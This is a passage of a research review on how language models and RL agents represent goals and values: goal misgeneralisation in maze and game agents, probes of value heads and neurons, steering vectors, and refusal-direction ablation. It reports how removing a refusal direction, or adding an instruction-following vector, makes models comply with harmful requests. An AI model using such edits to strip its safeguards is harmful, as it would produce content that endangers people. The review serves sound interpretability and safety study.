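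The variety of a model's training may affect how many mechanisms support a value. A model trained in a few narrow settings may behave well because of many local habits, as in shard theory, while a model with much more varied training may behave equally well because of one general strategy. If that strategy is reward-seeking, the model's apparent honesty and harmlessness both depend on its belief about what the grader will reward, so a change in that belief could change both at once.

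Evidence that reward-seeking grows in real models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and later versions followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

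Whole strategies can compete within a network, but a network can also use several features at once. Suppose a model computes a refusal score as a weighted sum of three features, each equal to 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The weights start at zero, and the target score for harmful requests is 1. Gradient descent raises the three weights equally and stops when each is 1/3. If the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 0.5, it can lose any one feature and still refuse harmful requests, because the score falls only to 2/3. Training has produced functional redundancy without anyone designing it.

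The outcome is different if one feature is more prominent, equaling 2 for harmful requests while the other two still equal 1. Gradient descent now raises its weight twice as fast, and because the feature itself is also twice as large, it contributes 0.67 of the final score, four times the 0.17 that each of the others contributes. The model can lose both weaker features and still refuse. If it loses the prominent one, the score drops to 0.33 and the model complies with the harmful request, even though the other two features still work.

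## Evidence from small trained agents whose goals are known

The calculations so far show what training could produce, but finding out what it does produce requires a network whose goals researchers can check. That is hard with a chatbot, since nobody can list all the situations in which being honest and pleasing the user require different answers. It is much easier with an agent in a simple video game, because the experimenter writes the reward and so knows what training rewarded. The experimenter can then rearrange the game to see what the agent pursues.

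*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent dodged as well as before but usually ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: in a new environment the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. This is different from a loss of skill, which would show up as mistakes such as falling into a pit.

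More varied training reduces misgeneralisation, which fell sharply when coins were placed randomly in just 2 percent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere.

Which goal an agent learns also depends on which features it picks up most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape counted for more than colour in a different maze game. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes, some with a second round of training on another object, and tested each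 agent on 276 pairs of objects. They then used some of the pairs to fit a score for every object, as in chess ratings. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never had to choose between in training.

Preferences from the first round of training often survived the second. If the two target objects shared a feature, the agent came to value the new object's other feature less than it otherwise would have. This resembles the three-feature calculation above, in which little was learned about the other features because one was prominent. But Brown and Young studied only behaviour, so their results can't show where in the network a preference is stored.

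### The mouse that sometimes ignored the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained fifteen networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In the first network's training mazes, the cheese was always in the top-right corner square. In the second's, it was somewhere in the top-right 2×2 squares, and so on up to 15×15. Researchers still use versions of this task, for example in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

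*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of the network trained on the 5×5 region. The network has 3.5 million parameters and fifteen *convolutional* layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. When the cheese was placed anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the top-right corner, and occasionally reached neither.

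To find out what determined whether the mouse went to the cheese, Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a *decision square*. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model given three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 percent of the time. Two of these were the walking distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even when the walking distance was the same, although the mouse can't walk through walls. Cheese that looked close seemed to attract the mouse, which fits shard theory's view that particular contexts activate particular goals.

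### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16×16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids while moving the cheese, and picked out eleven channels whose positive activations moved with it.

They then tested whether the channels affected behaviour by overwriting all eleven with activations recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should not change the mouse's moves when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11 percent of cases when the locations matched and in 40 percent when they differed. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with some other information.

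A second test compared them with eleven randomly chosen channels by averaging the change in the mouse's move probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes.

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese location changed. The difference is modest, and Mini and colleagues admit that it is smaller than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese. An average over all squares may also hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

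### Redirecting the mouse

Next the researchers tried to send the mouse to places they chose. They set a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven, to a large positive value at the grid position matching the target. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese, although they had changed only one of 32,768 activations.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and targeted every square of a maze in turn. For each target they took the probabilities p₁ to p_t that the network gave to the t moves along the shortest route, and calculated

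P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t),

which is a kind of average probability per step. In 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are not success rates. If every step had probability 0.647, the mouse would walk a ten-step route without a single wrong move only 1.3 percent of the time, against 2.6 percent at 0.695. It could still arrive after a detour.

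Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network must track cheese in other ways that they had not found. The edits also worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the route between the mouse's starting point and the top-right corner, which is unsurprising because they did not change whatever draws the mouse to the corner. The unedited mouse often ignores distant cheese too, so even a perfect imitation of cheese would give only partial control.

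The researchers also tried steering with whole vectors. They subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese to get a "cheese vector", and made a "top-right vector" by similarly comparing mazes with and without a path to the extreme corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the top-right vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

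Subtracting the cheese vector seems to hide the cheese from the mouse rather than make the mouse want it less. In many mazes, the mouse behaved after the subtraction just as it did with no cheese there, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Adding the vector did not strengthen the attraction, as it should have if the vector controlled how much the mouse wanted cheese. An added "cheese here" signal, however, would change little where the network already detects cheese.

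The same doubt applies to the eleven channels. They may represent where the cheese is without making the mouse go there, just as moving a restaurant's sign redirects hungry people without changing how hungry they are. But in such a simple network, wanting cheese may just be a computation that sends the mouse wherever these channels are most active, in which case the channels are part of the goal. Either way, the experiments reveal more about how the network represents the goal's location than about what sets the goal's strength.

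### Whether the goal is redundant and distributed

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The experiments with channel 55 support the claim that they are retargetable, at least for targets near the mouse's usual route.

The claim that the channels are redundant is based on how many were found by eye. This shows that there are several channels, but not that they can substitute for one another, because the study does not report removing them one at a time and then all together. In an informal check, setting channel 55 to zero weakened cheese-seeking slightly. Perhaps the other channels made up for the loss, or perhaps channel 55 normally contributes little. Redirecting the mouse with an extreme value does not show which explanation is correct.

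The eleven channels may not be interchangeable either. For some experiments the researchers used a subset of seven that they called "effective".

The evidence that the signal is distributed is somewhat better. Editing several channels redirected the mouse more reliably than editing one, even when the single channel was edited more strongly, so the signal is not confined to one channel. Real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably still. But eleven channels are only 9 percent of the layer, and within each one the signal is concentrated at the cheese's position. Someone who divides the network by position could fairly call the representation localised.

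### Plans spread over many channels

Since this early study, researchers have learned much more about networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. A plan connects a goal to the next move, though it is distinct from the goal itself.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network with three layers that each run three times before every move. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it and which way the agent would push a box off it. The probes worked about equally well at all three layers.

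The researchers then used the probes' directions to change the agent's plan. In 200 specially built levels, the agent could take a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They added the direction for "never step here" along the short route and a nudge towards the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route 90 to 99 percent of the time, depending on which layer they edited. Edits to a box's route worked 56 to 81 percent of the time. Adding random vectors of similar size worked in about a third of cases or fewer, with large variation. Editing any one layer was often enough, but this does not show that the layers are independent backups, because they feed into each other several times per move and a change in one soon reaches the rest.

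*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way to read the plan in another network of this design. The researchers inspected all 96 of its channels and identified 59 "path channels" that show where boxes or the agent will go. For example, a channel for "down" is active at squares where a box will move down. To test their labels, the researchers erased what chosen channels had stored from earlier steps.

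| Channels erased | Fall in share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

This is one of the few experiments on an agent that removes both some and all of a representation. Erasing 37 of the 59 path channels, or 63 percent, caused 72 percent of the damage that erasing all of them did. If the channels were backup copies of each other, the 22 that remained should have prevented most of that damage. The plan is distributed across the channels, but most of them seem to be needed, partly because they do different jobs. Some store moves for the next few steps, while others store moves for much later, so that the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions.

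The plan also passes through a bottleneck of four channels, which collect the next move and send it to the part of the network that acts. By editing these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent take a different move 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.3 percent for the twenty channels that store box movements. Someone who wanted to control this agent could change those four channels and ignore the 59 path channels. A value represented by many components is still vulnerable to a common-cause failure if they all act through a few others.

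This network's preference for short routes does not seem to be stored in any path channel. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training and generally takes short routes, but the activations in the path channels do not reflect a route's length. The network builds its plan by extending paths a few squares at a time from the boxes and from the targets. A shorter path usually connects first and then suppresses competing paths. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Looking for a "shorter is better" direction in the path channels would therefore miss a preference that is obvious from behaviour. The same mechanisms for extending and selecting paths appeared in four other networks that the team trained separately.

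### A language model finding its way through a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied the maze test to GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a grid written out as text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. A small neural network trained on the activations of one middle layer could identify what was in each square about 70 percent of the time, and it usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. A linear probe was 39 percent accurate on 11×11 grids, so the model seems to represent the grid in a way that linear probes mostly can't decode.

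To see which activations the model used, the researchers recorded its activations on a second grid, where the agent or the goal was elsewhere and the best move was different. They then copied these activations into the model as it worked on the original grid. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts across three layers, but copying them at every layer did. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across layers.

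That may be right, but the test is weak evidence for it. Replacing the activations for the grid's text at every layer is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so we would expect the move to change. The researchers did not try small groups of layers, which would show how widely the information is spread. The failure at single layers could also have other explanations. For example, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the move is usually fixed by the end of that text.

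The goal in this experiment also came from the prompt, whereas a value is a lasting tendency. Another result from the study is closer to a value. When the grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training text that keys help players make progress in games. They did not look for where the model stores this tendency.

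### From a place to a principle

The main obstacle to applying these results to chatbots may be how transformers arrange their activations rather than the models' size, even though GPT-OSS-20B has nearly six thousand times as many parameters as the maze network. Mini and colleagues could find cheese-tracking channels by eye because a convolutional network keeps its activations laid out like the image. A transformer's residual stream has no such layout, so researchers must rely on labelled examples.

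The goal of reaching cheese also differs from a goal like honesty because cheese has a position, so researchers can move it and see what a perfect edit to the network would achieve. That comparison showed Mini and colleagues that their eleven channels were only part of the mechanism. Researchers can't produce a "more honest" input by moving one object, because whether an answer is honest depends on what the model represents as true and on what the user will understand by the answer. Without such a benchmark, it is harder to tell when they have missed part of the mechanism.

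The methods transfer to language models more easily than the findings do. Researchers can overwrite a language model's activations with ones from a matched text example, then compare the result with that of overwriting randomly chosen components. The subtraction that produced the cheese vector is a simple version of the difference of means, which studies of refusal often use as a first step.

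## Evidence from reading activations: which heads, neurons and directions track values

Researchers have used labelled examples to search language models for the attention heads, neurons and directions that track values such as honesty. Several groups have concluded from these searches that a value depends on a small fraction of the network.

### Probing every attention head

In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate linear probe on every attention head of six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last three are a useful comparison because they are qualities of writing rather than values.

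The researchers gave each model a question with a finished answer and recorded every head's output at the last token. For honesty they used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong, each with true and false answers. For harmlessness they used about 49,000 conversations from a dataset in which people chose the better of two replies. They labelled the chosen reply harmless and the other harmful, although the rejected reply may have been worse without being harmful. Labels for the other four qualities came from human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. Each head's score was its probe's accuracy on new examples.

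In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3 percent of the 1,152 heads (at most 34) scored above 0.8 for each of harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness and coherence. Many more heads scored well for verbosity and complexity. The other five models had similarly sparse patterns, and the best heads for harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness were mostly in the middle layers. Ma and colleagues call the best-scoring heads "value heads" and conclude that language models rely on small, specialised components for core human values.

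The scores alone don't support that conclusion. Heads that score poorly one at a time can carry a clear signal together, like the 4,096 neurons in the earlier example. The models were also reading answers someone else had written. A head that distinguishes true answers from false ones doesn't necessarily make the model honest, since a model that lied deliberately would also have to represent which answer is true.

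### Masking the value heads

To test whether the value heads affect behaviour, Ma and colleagues masked the top 15 percent of heads for each quality by shrinking their outputs to a thousandth of normal size. For comparison, they also masked five random sets of the same number of heads. Another language model judged whether each answer was honest, or whether the model had avoided a harmful request. The table gives the share of answers that passed, averaged over the five sets for random masking.

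| Model | Honesty, unmasked | Random heads masked | Honesty heads masked | Harmlessness, unmasked | Random heads masked | Harmlessness heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
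| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Masking the honesty heads in Llama3.1-8B cut its honesty score from 0.61 to 0.14. Masking random heads cut it to about 0.40, so general damage could explain more than two fifths of the fall. The rest seems specific to the honesty heads, which is evidence of localisation. In all six models, masking the honesty heads did more damage than masking random ones, by 2 to 9 standard deviations of the random results.

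The evidence for harmlessness heads is much weaker. When Ma and colleagues masked these heads in Llama3.2-3B, harmlessness on one set of harmful requests fell to 0.34. In their first comparison, masking random heads lowered it further, to 0.24. That random set was unusual, since the five later ones averaged 0.44, but the difference between 0.44 and 0.34 is not statistically significant. In Yi-1.5-9B, the harmlessness heads mattered no more than random heads.

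The differences in the other four models are significant, but the test only compares the damage done by the harmlessness heads with the average for random sets. It does not measure how often a random set would do as much. In Llama3.1-8B, the result for the harmlessness heads is only 1.5 standard deviations below the random average, and in all six models it is within two, so some random sets would probably do as much damage.

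Masking the top 10 percent of helpfulness heads in Llama3.1-8B lowered helpfulness only from 0.85 to 0.71, whereas masking the top 15 percent lowered it to 0.34. If helpfulness depended only on the few most accurate heads, masking 10 percent should have been enough to cause the larger drop. Perhaps the next 5 percent can partly compensate when those heads are masked, but nobody has tested this by masking that 5 percent alone.

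The judge saw the answer but not the question, so it might have marked a garbled answer as dishonest or unhelpful. Qwen3-8B agreed to plan a lottery scam when its harmlessness heads were masked, but then repeated the same few sentences. The judge is also less reliable on honesty than on harmlessness. Its agreement with a human on 50 answers was 0.62 for honesty and 0.88 for harmlessness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

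Ma and colleagues tried to rule out general damage from masking by measuring how well four of the models predict ordinary text. The prediction error was the same to two decimal places whether they masked value heads, random heads or no heads. They infer that the value heads do little besides represent values. However, masking random heads had changed these models' answers considerably, so it should have changed their predictions at least slightly. The identical figures might mean the masking was not working in this test.

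### How labels and overlaps change the picture

Which heads count as value heads depends on how researchers label the examples. Ma and colleagues first counted answers rated 0 or 1 as incoherent, then repeated the analysis counting only those rated 0. The two rankings of coherence heads had a correlation of 0.24. In Llama3.1-8B, masking the heads selected with the first labeling cut coherence from 0.79 to 0.22, while masking those selected with the second left it at 0.85. The helpfulness heads were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two rankings.

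Most value heads also track more than one value. In Llama3.1-8B, the top 15 percent of heads for each value is about 154 heads, and the lists for honesty and harmlessness share 95. Two random lists of this length would share about 23. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's theoretical argument for combining interventions, which assumes that the sets of heads for different values barely overlap.

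Within the shared heads, the directions for honesty and harmlessness are nearly perpendicular, at an average angle of 94 degrees. Those for harmlessness and helpfulness are closer, at 64 degrees. Honesty and harmlessness therefore look mostly separate at the level of directions, even though they share heads. Damage to those heads could weaken both values at once, a common-cause failure, but an attacker who removed only one direction might leave the other value intact.

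Pushing the heads' activations in the positive direction had modest effects. It raised Yi-1.5-9B's honesty from 0.62 to 0.69, but changed harmlessness by only 1 to 3 points in the three larger models, including a decrease in Qwen3-8B. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully establish that these heads cause the behaviour.

### Value neurons

Other researchers have looked for values in individual neurons. Many of them use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which sorts ten values, including security, tradition, benevolence and achievement, into four groups: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement. These studies cover a wider range of values than safety research usually does, since favouring tradition, for example, makes a model neither safer nor more dangerous.

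Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, compared neurons under opposite instructions. They gave a model a description of a person with some value, or of a person with the reverse, and told it to adopt that outlook while answering questions about everyday dilemmas. For each neuron they calculated

δ = p⁺ − p⁻,

where p⁺ is the share of prompts with the value on which the neuron's summed activation was positive, and p⁻ is the same share for the reversed value. A neuron counted as a value neuron if δ was above 3 percentage points or below −3.

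Under this rule, at most 57 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B (under 0.4 percent) were value neurons. Most were near the middle of the network. The researchers then amplified the neurons that favoured a value and suppressed those that opposed it. A judge model scored how strongly the answers expressed the value, from 1 to 5. For openness to change, the edited model scored 4.68, compared with 4.20 to 4.42 when the researchers chose neurons by three other methods. The score rose steadily as they increased the number of edited value neurons from 10 to 50, while editing the same number of random neurons made little difference.

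The comparison with random neurons is good evidence that these neurons can influence which values a model expresses. The 0.4 percent figure is weaker evidence of how localised values are, because it depends on the threshold. Su and colleagues found that a lower threshold, which includes more neurons, moves the value scores further but makes the text worse, so they chose 3 points as a compromise. Neurons below that threshold therefore seem to affect values too. They also did not switch the value neurons off to see whether the value disappeared, so the experiment does not show that a model needs these neurons to express the value.

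A different definition would pick out different neurons. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) describes a search across twelve values that favours neurons active for one value and quiet for the rest. It measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread with the entropy

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the share of the neuron's activity that belongs to value k. H is 0 for a neuron that responds to only one value and about 2.5 for one that responds equally to all twelve. Consider a neuron that is active for both security and tradition but silent for their opposites. It would pass Su and colleagues' test for both values, but it would look less specific under the entropy measure.

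### Directions and matched examples

How accurately a direction represents a value depends on the example texts used to find it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, asked GPT-4o for texts that do and do not express the value of security. The positive texts were full of words such as "digital", "online" and "financial", while the negative ones hardly covered those subjects. A probe trained on these texts would partly learn to detect computer security.

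Jin and colleagues fixed this by having GPT-4o rewrite each positive text so that the characters act on the opposite value in the same situation. Before the rewriting, 22 of the 25 most frequent words in the positive texts were not among the 25 most frequent in the negative texts. After the rewriting, only 8 were not. They then trained a linear probe at each layer, which took only about 100 pairs of texts, and used the probe's weight vector w as the value direction.

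To steer the model, they pushed the activations h along this direction just far enough for the probe to report the value with a chosen probability P. The size of the push is

ε = (log(P / (1 − P)) − w · h − b) / ‖w‖,

and they left h alone when the probe already gave a higher probability. In a study of Llama-2-7b-chat, three people judged that 79 to 87 percent of the steered answers gave priority to the intended value. Asking the model to play a person with that value succeeded 30 to 43 percent of the time. The steering also worked when the prompt told the model to violate the value, and directions from unmatched texts worked less well.

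Steering along these directions affects much more than values. On four multiple-choice exam subjects unrelated to values, it cut the model's accuracy from 47.6 to 27.2 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues raised accuracy back to 45.5 percent by adding a separate classifier that turns the steering off when a question has nothing to do with values.

They also did not steer the last five layers, because doing so made the text less fluent. They suggest that these layers still contain information about the value but are selecting words rather than processing it, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, a probe on the last layers could be very accurate even though the information it reads no longer influences the answer.

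### Values from training and values from instructions

A chatbot might recommend caution because training made it cautious, or because it was instructed to value security. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of value intrinsic and the second prompted, and ask whether models express both through the same mechanisms. The answer affects how to read the other studies, because Su and colleagues found their neurons by telling the model which outlook to adopt, whereas Jin and colleagues found their directions without such instructions.

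Han and colleagues collected 26,334 real user questions related to Schwartz's ten values. A model answered them with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and again with one telling it to hold a certain value. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each prompt condition, the researchers averaged the activations over every answer and took the difference in means between the two groups. This gave each value an intrinsic vector from the empty prompt and a prompted vector from the value prompt.

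The researchers isolated what is unique to the intrinsic vector by projecting the prompted vector out of it, and did the reverse for the prompted vector. To sort neurons in a similar way, they took those whose output vectors lay most strongly in the plane containing both value vectors, then labelled each neuron as shared, intrinsic or prompted according to its angle within that plane.

The two vectors pointed in broadly similar directions at every layer, and amplifying the shared neurons often increased value expression more than amplifying the unique ones. The shared directions for the ten values formed roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, with similar values next to each other and opposed values on opposite sides, while the directions that distinguished intrinsic from prompted values did not. The shared part therefore seems to encode most of each value's meaning.

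Steering with the part unique to the intrinsic vector gave more varied wording, while steering with the part unique to the prompted vector made the model repeat obvious keywords such as "achieve" and "excellence". Subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted vector gave a similar vector for all ten values, which suggested that the difference reflects a general tendency to follow instructions. Han and colleagues tested this with system prompts that told the model to play characters such as an explosives expert, followed by harmful requests. On one benchmark, adding the average difference vector raised the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully from 13.3 to 97.2 percent. Researchers who look for a value by telling a model to hold it may therefore be partly detecting the model's tendency to follow instructions.

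The intrinsic vector may partly reflect the topic, because answers that express security and answers that do not will often be replies to different questions. Jin and colleagues designed their matched pairs to solve this problem.

Trained and prompted values use partly separate mechanisms, but this does not mean that either mechanism can back up the other. Han and colleagues removed the shared part from the vectors they added to the model, but not from the model's own activations, so they did not test whether a trained value survives without the mechanism for prompted values, or the reverse.

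### Good deeds, good grammar and high prices

A direction that separates good deeds from bad ones might represent morality or something broader, such as approval. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this in *Value Entanglement* by comparing moral, grammatical and economic goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. They made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, and four more that mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a watch, at different prices.

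People's ratings of morality and grammaticality had a correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammaticality score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in poor villages. Bad grammar hardly affected the model's moral ratings, so the influence ran mostly from morality to grammar.

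Cho and colleagues found this confusion of morality and grammar in most of the open models they tested, but not in the closed ones. Confusion of morality with economic value was more widespread. The economic ratings from GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, correlated at 0.46 with morality and 0.61 with the real price. The economic results are harder to interpret because the researchers compared the models with retail prices rather than human ratings, and people rating the economic value of a whole sentence might also have been influenced by what happens in it.

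The activations showed a similar overlap. Cho and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of goodness as the difference of means on separate examples, then measured where the test sentences fell along each direction. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. For morality and price, the correlation was positive in early layers but reached −0.80 in a middle layer, so the overlap is not simply one "good" direction shared throughout the network.

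To see whether the moral direction r was causing the confusion, they reversed it:

h′ = h − 2(r · h) r.

The intervention subtracts twice as much as ordinary ablation, so it flips the moral component instead of removing it. The correlation between the model's economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55, and its grammar ratings also improved. Moral information had apparently been interfering with both kinds of rating. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change.

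In the same experiment, ordinary ablation of the moral direction did not reliably affect moral ratings, and Cho and colleagues suggest that the model may represent morality more redundantly or more strongly than they expected. Even reversing the direction in a middle layer only lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68, so the model must have had another source of moral information. It might have used other directions, or later layers might have worked out the morality of the sentence again, a form of self-repair. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because the researchers changed one layer at a time.

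### Whether other tasks disturb values

In *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that the residual stream is a poor place to keep a value. Most of what the layers add to it concerns the current task, such as continuing a story or writing code. They believe these stronger task signals can distort the weaker value signal, particularly when a prompt is unfamiliar or hostile.

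Their remedy is a separate module that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The module reads the activations at one fairly late layer and compresses them into 128 or 256 numbers that represent how harmful the text is. It calculates what change in those numbers would make the text safer, then converts that change into five to ten artificial tokens and inserts them after the user's prompt. Later layers can attend to these tokens like any others, and the module updates them every five tokens of the answer.

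The module cut the attack success rate on a standard set of attacks from 67 to 18.5 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, with small losses on general knowledge and arithmetic tests. It also increased text generation time by 52 to 65 percent. Inserting tokens worked better than adding the same correction directly to the residual stream, which left the model less safe and much less fluent.

Chen and colleagues support their claim that the module's representation is more stable by comparing it with ordinary probes on a dataset not used to train the module. They measured the probability that a detector scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing.

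| Detector | Familiar kind of data | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.880 | 0.554 |
| Small neural network | 0.906 | 0.575 |
| The value module | 0.963 | 0.794 |

The linear probe's accuracy fell almost to chance, which is a reason to be cautious about every probe result in this field. Ma and colleagues ranked attention heads by probe accuracy on new examples from the same dataset, but high accuracy of that kind doesn't guarantee that a probe has found anything general.

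But the table does not show that task signals disturb the model's own values. A probe can fail on new data because it learned quirks of its training set, while the model still represents harmfulness along another direction. The module reads the same layer of the residual stream and reaches 0.794, so that layer must contain much of the information about harmfulness.

For the same reason, the module is only partly independent of the model. If a disguised request makes the model's activations look harmless, the module has no other input that could reveal the harm. It could still help when the activations indicate harm but the model's output doesn't reflect it.

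### Questionnaires and conduct

Researchers still need a measure of a model's values to compare with its activations, and many use questionnaires written for people. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 models 150,000 survey-style queries and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people. The models' answers clustered around what the researchers call an idealised core, much more tightly than people's did. They treat this as evidence that models have values of their own, but it might also mean that training taught the models similar ways of answering surveys.

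They also observed that models' answers to subjective questions can vary with small changes in wording, or even between identical runs. They demonstrated the second effect with an emoji-prediction task, on which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions over five runs. Inconsistency on this task does not establish that a model's values are unstable.

Su and colleagues also object to questionnaires because asking a model whether it is important to be rich may reveal what it understands about the value rather than what it would choose. Han and colleagues' results suggest that the format matters. When the model chose from a six-point scale, steering with the part unique to prompted values moved its answers by an average of 1.62 points across five languages, compared with 0.47 for the part unique to intrinsic values. When it answered in its own words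 and a judge scored the replies from 0 to 10, the two had almost the same effect, at 0.52 and 0.48. The apparent advantage of prompted values may therefore have come largely from the questionnaire.

The harmlessness tests avoid this problem because they measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not what it reports about itself. The evidence for honesty comes from trivia questions, which a model can get wrong simply because it doesn't know the answer. A better test would give a model a task that it fails, then check whether masking its honesty heads makes it more likely to claim that it succeeded.

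## Evidence from removing or adding a direction: how refusal is represented

Removing or adding a direction can show whether a model uses it to decide when to refuse, which probes alone can't show. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) ran both tests on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Much of the later research on refusal extends or disputes its result.

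### The two tests

For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions, each the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a second set of instructions while changing the model least in other respects.

They then projected the direction out of each model's activations while it responded to 100 new harmful requests. The unaltered models refused nearly all of these, but without the direction they refused far fewer and wrote harmful answers. They also added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began refusing those. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". The added vector was only as long as the average gap between activations on harmful and harmless requests,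 so this change was much closer to the models' normal activity than the very large ones in the *Neuron Persona Library* experiments.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Necessary means that the model stops refusing when the direction is removed, and sufficient means that adding it makes the model refuse even when nothing in the request calls for refusal.

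Finding a direction that stops refusal when removed and causes it when added does not show that refusal has only one representation. A model could have a second direction whose removal stops refusal just as well, and researchers who keep only the best candidate would not find it. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

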